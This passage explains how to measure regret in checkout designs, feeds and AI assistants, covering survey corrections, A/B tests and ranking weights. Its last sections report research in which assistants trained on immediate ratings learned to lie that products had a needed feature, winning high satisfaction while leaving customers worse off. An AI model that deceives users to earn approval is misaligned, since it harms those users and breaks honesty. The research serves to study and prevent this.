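| Museum replication | 2,600, each asked about one period | 58% | 51% |

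The museum figures come from *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023), which used an exhibit in Chicago where visitors hung cards on one of two pegs. The shift is in the same direction but is about seven points instead of 37. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were too young to have long-standing regrets, though they don't know. *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (Yeung, 2021) repeated four original studies online with 988 people and found the pattern in three of them, with smaller effects. It did not find the pattern in the study that the museum used.

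None of this research covers the weeks or months that matter to a shop, but it does suggest a problem with comparing checkouts. Yeung notes that "action" could mean either doing something or changing something. A shopper who ticks an empty box to buy the unwrapping service has acted by either definition, while one who leaves a pre-ticked box alone buys it by doing nothing. If people regret actions sooner than inaction, a survey after one week could find more regret per sale with the empty box, even if the pre-ticked box sold more unwanted services.

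The shop should survey both groups on the same dates, say after a week and after three months, and include people who didn't buy. It should also ask how strongly people feel, because a wistful thought about a missed discount shouldn't count the same as anger at an unexpected charge. *Varieties of regret*, a joint paper by researchers who had disagreed about the long-run pattern, discusses whether lasting regrets about things people didn't do are mostly wistful.

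### Correcting the reported share

Bad luck and hindsight make some people regret choices they had good reason to make, while forgetting and flattering memories stop others from reporting regret about choices they would not stand by. If an evaluator can estimate how often each kind of error occurs, she can correct the share of people who report regret.

Let t be the share of customers whose choice went against their considered preferences. The detection rate d is the share of these customers who report regret. The false-regret rate f, as before, is the share of the others who report it anyway. The share who report regret is then

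r = t × d + (1 − t) × f,

and solving for t gives

t = (r − f)/(d − f).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that 30% of the shop's customers report regret, detection is 80% and false regret is 15%. The estimate is

(0.30 − 0.15)/(0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 23%.

The result depends heavily on the false-regret rate:

| False-regret rate | Estimated true share, if 30% report regret and detection is 80% |
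|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 25% | 9% |

A shop that knows only the 30% can't tell whether a third of these sales were unwanted or fewer than a tenth. If the false-regret rate is above 30%, the formula gives a negative number, which means at least one of the assumed rates is wrong for these customers.

To estimate the two rates, the shop needs customers whose considered preferences it already knows. To estimate f, the false regret rate, it could survey people who ticked an empty box, read the description, and confirmed the next day that they wanted the service. If 30 of 200 later report regret, f is about 15%. To estimate d, the detection rate, it could ask a sample of shoppers before the checkout which extras they want, then survey those who said they didn't want unwrapping but bought it through the pre-ticked box. If 40 of 50 report regret, d is about 80%. Both groups should get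 the same survey as everyone else, after the same delay.

These rates are uncertain too. With 30 regrets among 200 people, the false-regret rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 21%, which alone moves the estimate from about 28% at the low end to about 16% at the high end. Neither group is typical, either. People who read the description and confirm their choice probably regret it less than people who would have been mildly content with the service, which would make the shop's figure for f too low and its estimate of unwanted sales too high. Shoppers who have just said they don't want unwrapping may be quicker to notice the charge, which would make d too high and the estimate too low.

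A question that uses the word "regret" may also miss some cases. Only 10 of the 213 regrets that Gilovich and Medvec collected were about events beyond the person's control. A customer who thinks the shop tricked her may therefore say that she is angry but has nothing to regret. Asking whether she would want the charge removed would count her case.

### People who do not answer

The correction applies to people who answered the survey. Suppose that the shop writes to 1,000 customers, 200 answer, and 60 of these, or 30%, report regret. The other 800 might all have reported regret, or none of them might have. If a is the share who answer, the share of all customers who would report regret lies between

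a × r and a × r + (1 − a),

which here is between 6% and 86%.

Writing to 10,000 customers wouldn't narrow this range if four in five still didn't answer. The usual way to get a single figure is to assume that customers who don't answer are like those who do, but angry customers may be keener to reply, or may have stopped opening the shop's emails.

The shop would do better to pick a random sample of the customers who did not answer, say 100 of the 800, and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls, a shorter form or a payment.

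| What the shop learns | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first 200 answers | 6% | 86% |
| 70 of the 100 answer, and 14 report regret | 17% | 41% |
| All 100 answer, and 20 report regret | 22% | 22% |

In the last row, the silent customers' rate is 20%, so the overall estimate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%. Sampling error adds about six points either way, because the shop reached only 100 of the 800. In the middle row, 30 people remain unreachable, so the rate among the silent customers could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, before sampling error. The 70 answers still narrow the range for the overall rate from 80 points to 24. The follow-up should use the same wording and preferably no live interviewer, since people may be more polite on the phone.

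Records can help as well, because they cover everyone. If 40 of the 800 silent customers have asked for their money back, saying they never wanted the service, the shop can count them as regretting it, and the lower bound rises from 6% to 10%. If the silent customers return or cancel things much more often than those who answered, it is probably wrong to assume that the two groups are alike.

The shop should deal with missing answers first, then correct for imperfect reports. With the same detection and false-regret rates, a reported regret rate of 22% becomes an estimated 11% of sales that customers would not stand by. The range in the middle row becomes roughly 3% to 40%. The original 200 answers alone would have been compatible with any share of sales from 0% to 100%.

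### Better options that people never saw

Some customers can't report regret because it depends on a comparison with a better option, and they don't know they had one. In the pricing contest, two groups of students lost the same $10 prize. Those who learned that both of their arrangements were wrong marked their regret at 66, compared with 146 for those who had rejected the right one.

Suppose a phone company sells a $35 plan on its front page and hides a $20 plan two menus down. Of 1,000 customers on the $35 plan, 400 use so little data that the cheaper one would have been enough. In a survey, only 4% say they regret their plan. The 400 don't know about the cheaper plan, so their detection rate is close to zero. If the company estimated that rate from customers who knew about both plans, the estimate would be far too high for the 400.

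The company can show a random group of customers all the plans that were on sale when they signed up, then ask about regret. If 30% of this group report it, most of the extra 26 points come from people who had not seen the alternative. The question may also suggest regret to them, so another group should see a plan that would clearly have suited them worse. If 6% of that group report regret, suggestion probably explains about two of the 26 points.

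The company should show customers only the options they could have chosen, not how those options later turned out. Baron and Hershey had 40 people judge someone who took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Telling a traveller that her fare fell the day after she booked would produce this kind of regret, which the booking page could not have prevented.

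Another approach is to calculate the loss without asking anyone. The 400 customers each overpay by $15 a month, or $6,000 in total. This is close to algorithmic regret, and it includes people who will never learn about the cheaper plan. But this requires assuming that customers care only about price and data. Some may have wanted the larger plan for a trip, or for the comfort of not having to track their data use.

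### Using a rare but clear signal as an anchor

A feed shows each user hundreds of items, far more than she could answer questions about, and records huge numbers of clicks and likes whose meaning is unclear. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed using a rare but much clearer signal, which they call an anchor, to interpret these common ones. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button. Few people press it, but pressing it is a fairly clear sign that the user didn't want the item.

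Their statistical model treats the value of an item to the user as something that nobody observes directly, and uses the anchor to learn how other behaviour relates to it. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose that users press the button on a share s of the items they don't want and never on items they do want. Then, for any other behaviour,

share with a button press = share unwanted × s.

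This is the earlier correction with a false-regret rate of zero and a very low detection rate. If users press the button on 0.5% of unwanted items, invented figures for a feed might look like this:

| What users did with the item | Button presses per 100,000 items | Estimated share unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it | 10 | 2% |
| Opened it | 100 | 20% |
| Scrolled past it | 50 | 10% |

Even if nobody knows s, the table gives a ranking. Opened items were unwanted ten times as often as liked items, so it is a mistake for a feed to count an open and a like as equal successes.

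The method makes two strong assumptions. The first is that people almost never press the button on an item they wanted. That fails if they press it when they enjoy a topic but have seen enough of it today. The second is that the chance of a press on an unwanted item doesn't depend on what else the user did. The last row of the table shows why the second assumption matters. People who scroll past an item have less time to find the button. If they press it on only 0.1% of the unwanted items they scroll past, then half of all the items they scroll past were unwanted, rather than 10%, and people wanted those items less often than the ones they opened, rather than more often.

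An evaluator can check both assumptions with a small survey. She shows users items from their own history, including some on which they pressed the button, and asks which ones they had wanted to see. If they wanted many of the items on which they pressed the button, it is a poor anchor. If they pressed it on a very different share of the unwanted items they opened than of the unwanted items they scrolled past, she needs a separate value of s for each behaviour. Because presses are so rare, she would have to oversample items with a press and weight the answers to correct for this.

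The washing-machine seller could use refund requests with the reason "I never asked for this" as an anchor. Suppose 1 in 1,000 buyers who opened the description of the unwrapping service make such a request, compared with 8 in 1,000 who paid within ten seconds of reaching the page. If both groups are equally likely to complain about a charge they didn't want, unwanted sales are eight times as common among the fast payers. But people who rush through a checkout may be less likely to read the receipt, in which case the true ratio is higher than eight.

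## Comparing two designs in an experiment

People who rush through a checkout might regret buying the unwrapping service whatever the screen looks like. To find out how much the screen contributes, the shop has to show different screens to similar groups of people, which it can do by assigning customers at random. Suppose 1,000 customers see design A, where the box for the £15 service is already ticked, and another 1,000 see design B, where the box is empty. A few weeks later, the shop asks everyone who bought the service whether they regret it, and they all answer.

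| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| People shown the design | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bought the service | 100 | 60 |
| Regret buying it | 20 | 6 |
| Stand by buying it | 80 | 54 |
| Regret per buyer | 20% | 10% |
| Regret per person shown | 2.0% | 0.6% |

### Counting everyone who saw the design

The shop should compare regret per person shown each design. Random assignment made the two groups of 1,000 alike, apart from chance differences, but it did not make the 100 buyers under A similar to the 60 under B. The ticked box brings in customers who weren't paying attention, so comparing only buyers mixes up the design's effect on people with differences in who bought.

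B is better on both measures here, but the two measures can rank designs differently. Suppose a design C keeps the box ticked and prints the price in paler type, and 300 people buy the service, of whom 45 regret it. Regret per buyer is 15%, which looks like an improvement on A, but 45 customers in every thousand now regret buying the service, up from 20. A manager with a target for regret per buyer could meet it by selling the service to more people who don't much mind having it.

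Regret per person shown is also flawed, because a shop can reduce it to zero by not selling the service. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same point about regretted scrolling. The shop should therefore report the number of purchases people stand by as well as the number they regret. People stand by 80 purchases under A and 54 under B.

The survey should also include some of the people who didn't buy. If 1 of the 900 non-buyers under A and 5 of the 940 under B wish they had bought the service, total regret is 2.1% under A and 1.1% under B, so B's advantage shrinks a little. This still misses anyone who overlooked the empty box and doesn't know they missed an offer.

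### The people whose choice the design changed

A marginal chooser is someone who buys under one design but not the other. The shop can't identify these people, because each customer sees only one screen. It can still estimate how many there are and how they feel about the purchase, if it assumes that everyone who buys under B would also buy under A and feel the same about it.

On that assumption, A's 100 buyers include 60 who would have bought on either screen, 6 of them with regrets. The other 40 bought only because the box was ticked. They account for the remaining 14 regrets, so their regret rate is

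(2.0% − 0.6%) / (10% − 6%) = 14/40 = 35%.

So the extra sales from the ticked box are much worse than A's average of 20% suggests. But the other 26 marginal choosers stand by their purchase, and they would not have made it under B.

The assumption can fail if some people buy only under B. An empty box might lead a careful customer to read the description and decide she wants the service, while a ticked box might annoy her enough that she unticks it. Suppose 10 of B's 60 buyers are like this. Then 50 people, rather than 40, bought only under A. Between 14 and 20 of them regret it, depending on how many of the six B buyers with regrets are among those 10, so their regret rate is between 28% and 40%.

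The estimate is further off if the same person would feel differently about the same purchase under the two designs. Someone who wanted the service anyway may resent discovering that the shop ticked the box for her. If 12 of the 60 steady buyers regret the service under A, instead of 6, then only 8 of the 40 marginal choosers do, or 20%. Without an assumption about how the steady buyers feel, the rate among the 40 could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

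To check, the shop could ask some customers before checkout which extras they want. Those who say they want unwrapping will mostly buy it on either screen, so if they regret it more after using screen A, the screen has changed how they feel about it.

Even if the assumption holds, chance makes the 35% figure uncertain. A standard calculation for groups of this size gives a 95% interval from about 12% to 78%. The difference in regret per person shown each design is more reliable. It needs no assumption about what people would have done with the other design, and its interval runs from 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

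A is better for 26 people and B for 14, but the choice also depends on how much each person gains or loses. Suppose the service is worth nothing to the 14, so each loses £15, and worth £20 to each of the 26, so each gains £5. Switching from A to B would save the 14 a total of £210 and cost the 26 a total of £130, so B would be better. If the 26 valued the service at £25 each, the switch would cost them £260 and A would be better. In general, B is better if the average loss from a regretted purchase is more than 26/14, or about 1.9, times the average gain from a purchase that people stand by.

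This gain may be small. People like the 26 could have bought the service under B by ticking a box, and they didn't, so those who noticed the box can't have wanted it very much. Those who overlooked the box may have lost more, so the shop should ask non-buyers under B whether they saw it. The shop could also test a screen that makes everyone answer yes or no, which might keep most of the 26 purchases and prevent most of the 14.

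UK law rules out the pre-ticked box regardless of the calculation's result, but the calculation is still useful for choosing between lawful designs, such as an empty box and a separate page advertising the service.

### How many people the test needs

Before running the test, the shop has to decide how many customers to include. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If p is the regret rate per person shown, the number of people needed for each design is roughly

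n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)².

For 2.0% against 0.6%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0060) / 0.014² ≈ 1,020.

A smaller improvement takes many more people to detect:

| Regret per person under A | Regret per person under B | People needed per design |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.6% | 1,020 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,310 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |

A test with 300 people per design would detect the difference in the first row only about a third of the time, so a shop that found no difference would have learned very little.

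The survey can be small because only buyers can regret buying. Of 1,020 people shown each design, about 102 would buy under A and 61 under B. If only half of the buyers answer, and they are like the other half, the regrets the shop can count fall to 1.0% of people shown A and 0.3% of people shown B. The test then needs about 2,060 people per design. If the buyers who answer differ from the rest, a larger test won't help, and the shop needs to follow up with silent customers as described in the previous section.

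Comparing regret per buyer would take more customers here. Distinguishing a 20% regret rate from a 10% rate requires about 196 buyers per design, which means showing A to 1,960 people and B to 3,270.

### Experiments on articles, feeds and phone limits

Three experiments have compared systems by what people want on reflection instead of by what they click. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) studied recommendations of news articles. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined Twitter's ranking of posts. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested letting people limit their own phone use. Each experiment measured something related to regret, but none measured regret itself.

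| | Khambatta and colleagues | Milli and colleagues | Allcott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,488, of whom 2,504 were in the main comparison | 806 | 1,933 |
| What they compared | Articles chosen by ideal or by actual preferences | Twitter's engagement ranking and a newest-first feed | Having or not having a tool for setting time limits |
| Related quantity | Feeling better off after reading | Wanting to see tweets like this one | Limits that people set for themselves in advance |
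| Effect | 0.71 points higher with ideal preferences, on a 7-point scale | 0.06 standard deviations higher with the engagement ranking, but 0.18 lower for political tweets | 22 minutes a day less use with the tool, or 16% |

To build their recommender, Khambatta and colleagues had 898 people rate how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news article posts. In the main experiment, new participants rated 42 of the posts, and the system used their ratings to recommend one of the remaining ten articles. One group got a recommendation based on their predicted actual preferences, another got one based on their predicted ideal preferences, and a third got an article at random. The ideal-preference version was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference version was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

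When the two recommendations differed, 52% of people chose to read the article selected using actual preferences and 40% chose the one selected using ideal preferences. People also enjoyed the actual-preference article more, rating it 4.02 out of 7 against 3.52. But they felt better off after reading the ideal-preference article (3.91 against 3.20) and were more inclined to say their time had been well spent (4.26 against 3.87). A company that looked only at clicks, or even at enjoyment, would have picked the system based on actual preferences.

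Khambatta and colleagues had all the participants read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, to avoid comparing different sets of readers. The later ratings favoured ideal preferences both among people who had chosen the article and among those who had not. On a real site, though, fewer people would open the worthier article, and the experiment doesn't show what those who would not open it would do instead.

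Unlike the shop, the researchers could tell exactly whose article depended on the design, because the system worked out both recommendations for each participant before random assignment. The main comparison included only these 2,504 people. They made up about 58% of the two groups that received personal recommendations, if the three groups were equal in size. The rest would have got the same article under either design, so the average effect across everyone in those two groups would be about 0.4 points, rather than the 0.71 found in the main comparison.

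Participants gave these ratings straight after reading, and some may have felt they ought to value finance tips. Asking them a month later whether they had used any of the tips would be a harder test.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each participant. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They then surveyed each participant, showing both sets in mixed order and asking, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

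People slightly preferred the tweets from Twitter's engagement ranking overall, but among political tweets they preferred those from the newest-first feed. The political tweets that the ranking selected expressed much more anger. The result for political tweets resembles regret per buyer, since the ranking affects which political tweets appear and may affect how many. A user could dislike the political tweets she gets and still be happier with the feed as a whole, so the overall preference is the better guide for judging the whole feed.

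That figure is weaker evidence in Twitter's favor than the company's own experiments, in which the ranking made people spend more time on the site. It also doesn't measure how people feel after a whole evening on Twitter. Someone may want every tweet she sees and still regret staying until midnight. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values expressed in the posts that X, formerly Twitter, promotes with the values that 715 of its US users say they hold.

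Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran their experiment in 2020 and described it again in a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an Android app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people chose it before they were tempted to exceed it, which makes it a fair sign of a considered preference.

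Setting a limit was optional, and 89% of the group set one. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, compared with people who didn't have the tool. This average includes the 11% who set no limit, so it is the effect per person offered the tool. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

The limits reduced signs of compulsive use, such as losing sleep over the phone, but it is less clear whether they made people happier. General well-being improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could be chance. Allcott and colleagues add that their surveys guided people through setting limits, and that offering the feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

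Allcott and colleagues point out that people may also come to regret a limit they can't relax, while a limit that is too easy to relax hardly constrains them. They randomly assigned participants to versions that let them extend a limit at once, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. The study lacks a measure of how often people in each version regretted the extra time and how often they regretted the limit, which an evaluator using the same design could add.

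### Larger tests on working platforms

More recent experiments have changed the feeds people use every day and then surveyed those people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants got either the ordinary feed or one of five rankings, most of them meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

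Hostility fell slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations on average across the five rankings. Active use rose by about 19 seconds a day on X and fell on the other two sites, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media. If engagement had been the only measure, the new rankings would have looked like a small success on X. The survey covered experiences and political attitudes but not regret.

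An experiment can also lose many of its participants before the analysis. In this one, about 17,100 people installed the extension, but Stray and colleagues analysed only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. They received 3,739 responses to the final survey. If one of the rankings had driven its unhappiest users to uninstall early, the analysis would have missed them. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes this less of a concern.

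Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a much larger test, with over 10 million users. Meta asked viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they had just watched matched their interests, trained a model to predict the ratings, and used the predictions to help rank videos. Compared with the old ranking, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

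These are Meta's own figures, and the survey question captures an immediate impression. A video about a viewer's favourite team matches her interests perfectly, even if it is the fortieth she has watched that night. Meta also collected the ratings during viewing sessions, so it would not have asked anyone who had given up on Reels because of the change. Meta reports that retention improved, so probably few people left for that reason, but if many dissatisfied users leave a product, its average rating could rise simply because they are no longer surveyed.

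People can also compare two whole feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed based on an interview with them to a baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline, and 23% had no preference. The interview-based feed was more popular, but moving everyone to it would make more than a quarter of these participants worse off by their own account. Like the 26 shoppers, they are a reason to count who loses from a change as well as who gains, and perhaps to let people choose.

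### Writing the plan before the test

An evaluator who measures many things will probably find a difference somewhere. Stray and colleagues announced ten main outcomes in advance and found clear effects on three. If a new design had no effect, testing ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level would still give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one apparent effect. The shop should therefore write down how it will judge the two checkouts before any customer sees either.

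| Decision | The shop's plan |
|---|---|
| Primary measure | Regret about buying the service, as a share of everyone shown the design |
| Reported next to it | Purchases people stand by, and regret among people who didn't buy |
| Delay | Four weeks after delivery for everyone; answers after one week are a secondary result |
| Reversal | The same refund, deadline, reminder and number of clicks under both designs |
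| Assignment | Each customer sees the same design on every visit |
| Size | At least 1,020 people per design, more if some won't answer, with no stopping early because the result looks good |
| Subgroups | New and returning customers, and customers who shop in a second language |

Keeping each user on one design matters because a design's effects can continue after the user stops seeing it. In another part of their experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people for three weeks to use social media less. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people were still using it 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If a platform switched users from one feed to another halfway through a test, habits from the first feed could affect the results for the second.

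Refunds need to be equally easy to get under both designs, because otherwise a difference in effort looks like a difference in regret. Suppose B comes with a one-click refund while customers under A have to telephone. Five of B's six unhappy buyers might get their money back, but only four of A's twenty. A shop that counted refunds would conclude that B was worse. Refunds can also affect survey answers, since a customer who has her £15 back may no longer feel any regret. The shop should count everyone who reports regret or asks for a refund, counting anyone who does both only once. If it also wants to test the one-click refund, it can run four groups, pairing each checkout with each refund method.

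An average can hide a group whose regret stays high under the new design. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers in each group shop in a second language. They account for eight of A's 20 regrets and five of B's six. Among everyone else, regret falls from 1.3% to 0.1%, but among these customers it falls only from 8% to 5%. They may be struggling with the description of the service, which is the same on both screens.

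But with 100 people in each group, the difference between eight and five could easily be due to chance. To detect a real fall from 8% to 5%, the shop would need about 1,050 second-language customers per design. It would have to show each design to about 10,500 customers, or 21,000 in all, unless it deliberately included more second-language customers. If it can't wait that long, it should publish the subgroup figures with their margins of error and treat them as a reason to run another test.

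The shop should also state in the plan how many purchases it would give up to prevent one that a customer regrets, counting only purchases that customers stand by. In the example the figure is about 1.9. If the shop waits until the results are in, a sales team that likes the ticked box will easily find reasons why 1.9 is too many.

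## Ranking content and training AI on later judgements

The shop's test compares two finished checkouts. A video platform can't test every possible order of its videos, but it can train a model to predict which ones each user would regret watching, and rank those lower. A company can likewise train an AI assistant to give advice that customers still approve of after following it. Both uses are riskier than comparing designs by regret, because optimizing for a measure favors whatever improves it, including changes that help no one.

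### Predicting the answers nobody gave

The platform first asks a random sample of viewers about particular videos. It trains a model to predict their answers from what it knows before a viewing, such as the video's topic and the user's history. It then uses the model to predict an answer for every user and every video it might show. Meta (2026) says that survey answers are extremely sparse, so its model also uses predictions of other events that its ranking system already makes.

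The prediction then goes into the ranking score. Suppose p₁, p₂ and so on are predictions of engagement, such as the chance of a click, and r̂ is the predicted chance that user u would regret seeing item i. The score is

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … − λ r̂(u, i),

where the weights w and λ determine how much each prediction counts. Take a simple feed that scores videos by predicted minutes watched, minus λ times predicted regret:

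| Video | Minutes watched | Chance of regret | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 3.0 | 40% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Tap repair | 2.2 | 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The repair video ranks higher once λ exceeds 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. At that weight, the platform gives up 2.7 minutes of watching to prevent one regretted view.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which already used predicted survey answers. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. This is weak, explaining only 4% of the variation, but it can still help a feed choose among many videos. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the 10% of videos with the highest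 predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average.

The model also has to predict answers to the right survey question. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low standard. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change, so it should settle the wording before it sees which content would rank lower.

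Ratings of single videos also miss regret about a whole evening. The platform could survey people about their last session and train a model to predict how much one more video would add to their regret. But in the phone study, predictions of which sessions people would regret were barely better than chance for new users, so this model would probably need several survey answers from each person.

### Choosing the weight

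To choose λ, the platform can randomly assign users to different values of λ and compare the results, using survey answers kept out of the model's training data. This comparison can show how much wanted viewing is lost and how many regretted views are prevented at each value, but the platform still has to decide how many minutes of wanted viewing it should give up to prevent one regretted view.

Many companies would prefer to pick the weights that keep the most users over the long run. Even this is difficult, according to Cunningham and colleagues, because a platform can run only a few large, long experiments, and in ordinary usage data, people who see different content also differ in other ways.

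A company that judges a ranking change after a few weeks can choose the wrong weight, even by its own standard of keeping users active. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of the comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active overall after two years.

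Some evidence suggests that ranking on survey answers can help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with better long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

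Meta has since published its Reels results, but trade press reports differ on how well the new system identifies what viewers want. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, reports that precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, while Social Media Today says it rose to more than 70%. Precision here presumably means the share of videos the system picked as good matches that viewers also rated as good matches. Neither figure measures whether viewers regretted the time they spent.

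X has come closest to naming regret as a target. Hypebeast's *Elon Musk Says X Algorithm Will Go Open Source* reports that Musk described the goal as maximising "unregretted user-seconds". X released its ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* (2026), and SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026) lists likes, replies and reposts among the behaviour the code uses. Those signals can't distinguish regretted time from other time, because people also reply to posts they wish they had ignored.

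A platform can also use behaviour to spot wasted clicks. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call it "tolerance" when a user carries on with something after realising it isn't interesting. On a video platform with millions of users, they stopped treating such viewings as ordinary signs of interest when training the recommender. The share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The result is encouraging and the method requires no survey, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people may return out of habit.

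### Rewarding an assistant after the outcome

A feed chooses among existing videos, while an AI assistant writes its own answers and can make them persuasive. Many companies train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People who give feedback at the end of a conversation have to guess how well the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess.

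Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose hindsight feedback instead, which means showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. Their definition of what the customer gains begins after the conversation ends, at time k:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the customer does, θ stands for her preferences, r is how good the result is for her at that moment, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. The two kinds of feedback estimate the average of U in different ways:

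- The foresight value averages over what the customer believes about the world after the conversation.
- The hindsight value averages over what a separate model of the world predicts, without using the conversation.

In the shopping task, an assistant advises a customer who needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and has three products to choose from. Each product has a price and eight features, which only the assistant can see. If the customer buys nothing, her true utility is 0. If the product lacks the feature she needs, it is −1. Otherwise it is

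price of the cheapest suitable product / price she paid.

If two televisions have 8K screens and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores about 0.77.

Suppose none of the three has an 8K screen. If the assistant admits this, the customer leaves and her utility is 0. If it claims that one does, and she is 95% sure it is telling the truth, she expects

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

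If she rates the answer on her expectations, the lie scores 0.90 and the truth scores 0. Once she learns that the screen isn't 8K, the lie scores −1. In a similar example from Liang and colleagues, a model trained on immediate feedback generated the false claim that two of three televisions had the feature, while the model trained on hindsight feedback generated the answer that none did.

The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. If the world model wrongly predicts that a television will break, it makes the same mistake whatever the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't gain by persuading her otherwise. The simulation does have to run long enough, though. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can change the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

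γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest r − lowest r)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and results between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A simulation that ends when the parcel arrives gives no reason to warn customers about a battery that fails after a year.

### Results with simulated and real shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback, so no person took part in training. Under "partial hindsight", the simulated customer learned only whether the product she bought had the feature she needed.

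The researchers used two standard training methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model on the feedback and then trains the assistant to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Llama-2-7B produced these results, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
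|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback left shoppers worse off than if the assistant had talked them all out of buying, which would have given a true utility of zero. Yet their satisfaction ratings were close to the maximum. Hindsight feedback still helped when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, with a utility of 0.12 under PPO. The same pattern held when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses.

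The researchers then had 200 people test a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO. Each participant had a requirement to meet and could ask the chatbot about features and prices. The chatbot's answers were generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study counts a return as regret.

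| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' ratings at the end of the conversation were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model. Thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations failed in a similar way, because users gave them to some conversations that ended badly.

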